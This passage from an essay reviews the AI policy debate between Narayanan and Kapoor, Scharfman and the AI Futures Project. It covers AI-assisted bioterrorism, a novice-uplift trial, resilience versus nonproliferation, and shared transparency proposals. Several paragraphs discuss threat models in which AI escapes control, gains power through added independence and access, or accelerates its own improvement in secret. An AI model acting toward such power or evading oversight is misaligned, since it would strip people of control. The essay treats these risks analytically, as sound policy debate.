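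In the essay, they say bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, since information about biological weapons is widely available online. An attacker still needs materials, access to specialized equipment and the skill to use it. In the May piece, they recommend better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help, so that governments can find gaps in these defences.

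In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, Scharfman treats biology as the most concrete catastrophic risk from AI. The risk requires only an AI that makes pathogens easier to design and produce, not one that acts on its own, and she says leading models already give meaningful help with this. She argues that even if companies keep the technology away from most criminals, governments will have it. She also accuses Narayanan and Kapoor of not addressing how different the world would be if anyone with a computer could make a weapon deadlier than a nuclear bomb.

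The best test of whether AI helps beginners in a laboratory is a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks similar to the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use mid-2025 AI models and the internet, and half could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

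This result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that practical skill is a bigger obstacle than information. But the percentages amount to about four people in one group and five in the other, and a trial this small would usually miss even a doubling of the success rate from 6% to 12%. The AI group also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, though the differences could have been due to chance. The trial is decent evidence that mid-2025 models didn't turn beginners into virologists, but weak evidence about smaller benefits. It doesn't show how much the far stronger models of late 2026 would help, or how much AI helps trained scientists, who already have most of the practical skills the beginners lacked.

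Downstream defences also have gaps in biology. If nine out of ten DNA suppliers check their orders, a terrorist can buy from the tenth, so screening works well only if nearly every supplier in the world does it. A new vaccine also takes months to make and distribute, whereas a software company can update a million computers overnight. These gaps are reasons to do more of what Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, but not to rely on it alone, since a model that refuses to help with viruses would put another obstacle in a terrorist's way.

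### Resilience and nonproliferation

The general policy behind these examples is resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm and keep working, which Narayanan and Kapoor take from the legal scholars Marchant and Stevens. Under a precautionary policy, a government restricts a technology in advance to try to prevent harm, while under liability it makes those responsible pay afterwards. Under resilience, it prepares before anything goes wrong so that accidents and attacks do less damage. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this because they think nobody can identify most of AI's risks before people use the technology.

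They sort resilience policies into four groups and say that the first three will help whatever happens with AI.

| Policies | Examples | If AI might escape control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strengthening society in general | Protecting the free press and fair labour markets | Still useful |
| Building knowledge and skills | Research on AI risks, technical experts in government, international cooperation | Still useful |
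| Preparing for particular harms | Early warning systems, incident reports, AI tools for software developers | Still useful |
| Making AI more widely available | Competition, open models, several regulators instead of one | Could make control harder |

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose nonproliferation even where governments could enforce it, because it makes society depend on a few organizations and a single kind of protection. In the 2000s, worms spread quickly because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows, and a flaw in one AI model could likewise affect every product built on it. A government that put all its effort into keeping a model secret would be unprepared if somebody stole it. If only a few companies knew how to build the best models, only their own researchers would have enough access to study how to make them safe.

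Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that nonproliferation can increase the risk of losing control. A developer that doesn't trust its users might let the model make safety decisions itself and give it more personal information to base them on. The model would then have more independence and access, which they think is how a dangerous AI would gain power.

The last row of the table shows a dilemma for policymakers. To control a rogue superintelligence, governments would want as few powerful systems as possible, under close supervision. But whoever controlled those systems could use them to spy on people, undermine elections or exploit workers, and spreading AI more widely would limit this power. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a compromise would work, because a step that reduces one danger increases the other. They recommend pursuing the policies in the last row cautiously for now and being ready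 to change course. This advice suits competition policy much better than open models, because governments can reverse a competition policy but nobody can take back an open model.

### What makes an intervention extraordinary

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the May 2026 piece in response to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepted their account of AI's slow effects on jobs but thought AI's dangers justified "extraordinary" regulation, including limits on what companies can sell. Narayanan and Kapoor define extraordinary interventions by three features: they restrict people because of harm that hasn't happened yet, burden people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypass normal lawmaking, for example through emergency powers. The more of these features a policy has, the stronger the reasons for it should be.

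Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't consider every restriction on AI extreme. They call export controls on chips modest, and say that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time to prepare. They worry about escalation, because a government serious about nonproliferation would have to control open-weight models, then paid access to closed ones, and perhaps the movement of researchers between countries. They ask people who favour extraordinary measures to say where they would stop.

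Narayanan and Kapoor warn against repeating past overreactions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making instructions on the internet. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and officials later reversed these restrictions, and encryption made online banking and shopping possible. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that society has also accepted new government powers, as when terrorists' use of dynamite led to more FBI surveillance. We therefore can't tell from history whether restrictions on AI would be reversed or accepted.

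AI Snake Oil's own proposals have some of the features it warns about. A law requiring DNA suppliers to screen every order would restrict companies because of attacks that haven't happened, and make them pay to prevent other people's crimes. I think such a law would be justified, because screening costs little and a pandemic could kill millions of people. But the same reasoning could justify requiring an AI company to test its model for dangerous biological skills before release. The distinction between protecting targets and restricting models therefore isn't enough to tell us which laws are reasonable. We also have to compare each law's cost with the harm it would prevent.

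Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the biggest weakness of resilience is that governments have hardly tried it. It requires lawmakers to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of hospitals, schools and companies to act, and they think the US government is bad at organizing this. A president can restrict a few AI companies much more easily. They conclude that governments will either invest in resilience or have to take harsher and less effective measures later. This seems plausible, but it means that restrictions should be compared with the amount of resilience governments will actually fund. If that amount is small, imperfect restrictions may be better than nothing, and a few months' delay would be worth more.

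### The critics' replies

The AI Futures Project says that Narayanan and Kapoor's dilemma attacks a policy that almost nobody supports. It doesn't want to ban open models while leaving companies alone, and it points out that most attempts to regulate AI safety have exempted open-source projects. It expects company models to become dangerous long before open ones do. It favours rules for companies and agreements between countries, such as one for the United States and China to both slow down. The group thinks these would reduce both the concentration of power and the risk of losing control of AI, because they would limit the most powerful organizations.

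This is a good answer to the claim that safety rules must favour big companies. It is less convincing about governments, because officials who could inspect every large data centre and decide which models to allow would gain a lot of power. The exception for open models works only while they are well behind the companies' models. If they are a few months behind, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, an agreement that covered only companies would protect people for a few months, unless slowing the companies also slowed the open projects.

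The group also doubts that spreading AI widely makes society more resilient. It asks whether a government tightening sanctions on terrorists after an attack would find it easier to deal with a few large banks or thousands of cryptocurrencies. The banks would clearly be easier to control. But Narayanan and Kapoor are mostly concerned with how much damage one failure does, and the collapse of a large bank hurts far more people than the collapse of a small cryptocurrency. If one copy of a dangerous model in the wrong hands is enough to cause a catastrophe, the model is more like the terrorists' money, which the government has to find everywhere. Otherwise, it is more like the failing bank.

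Narayanan and Kapoor also see no need to plan for a world beyond the one they describe, because they think people will understand it better when it is closer. They compare this to the early Industrial Revolution, when nobody could usefully have predicted electricity. The AI Futures Project guesses that this implies a gap of 50 to 100 years, but says some early work would be worthwhile even then. For example, people now wish that earlier generations had built more nuclear power stations and houses and used antibiotics more carefully.

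In all those examples, people could identify the cause of the problem at the time or soon afterwards. Work on controlling an AI that nobody has designed could turn out to be useless, as Narayanan and Kapoor say of much alignment research. But the rules and institutions they recommend, such as early warning systems and technical expertise in government, take years to build and don't depend on knowing what the AI will look like. Governments that started on them now would be doing most of the early work the group asks for.

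The two sides also disagree about research funding. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and propose as a compromise that governments fund more work on questions like how criminals actually use AI. The AI Futures Project replies that papers on issues such as bias and fairness already outnumber papers on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the main AI conferences. Both claims could be true, because a paper about bias in hiring software isn't research on how criminals use chatbots.

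Scharfman is closest to Narayanan and Kapoor on policy. She rejects their view of AI but thinks their conclusions about resilience and decentralization may be right, for almost the opposite reason. She thinks AI is so abnormal that the West can't risk slowing its defences while its adversaries improve their attacks.

### What both sides support

The AI Futures Project calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies". In November 2025, the two teams published a list of things they agree on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The list grew out of a workshop that July, where Kapoor, one member of the AI 2027 team and others looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find so few.

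The policies they support are mostly ways to find out what AI companies are doing:

- Companies that build the most advanced AI should have to disclose their safety measures and explain in detail why they think their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should test those systems during training and at the end of it.
- The law should give more protection to whistleblowers, employees who reveal dangerous or illegal conduct.
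- Outside researchers should have a safe harbour, meaning legal protection when they test a system in good faith.
- Information about safety incidents should reach the public quickly.

The two sides want these measures for different reasons. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the information will help hospitals, banks and regulators fix ordinary problems before they spread. If the AI Futures Project is right, it may give governments their only warning that AI has begun to improve itself rapidly. Both teams say such an acceleration would be dangerous if it happened in secret. They also agree that governments should hire more technical experts and that current AI shouldn't independently control critical systems such as nuclear weapons, data centres or government decisions.

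In the Asterisk statement, the teams also agree that alignment is unsolved, that it needs more research, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They still disagree about whether other controls will be enough for AI far more capable than people.

Agreement can be hard to turn into working rules, as with incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor note that the AI Incident Database, a public record of AI failures, takes its cases from the news, so it misses whatever journalists don't report. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents. But the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues, using the attack on Hugging Face as its main example, that this duty has important limits and that regulators should interpret it broadly so that similar cases don't go unreported. It adds that American state laws may also be poorly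 suited to such cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in May 2026 that they had yet to see concrete US federal action even on transparency, auditing and safe harbours, which both camps support. Even with better information, governments would face the harder decision of how to respond to it. The joint statement calls for governments to watch for a secret acceleration inside AI companies, but it doesn't specify what they should do if they find one.
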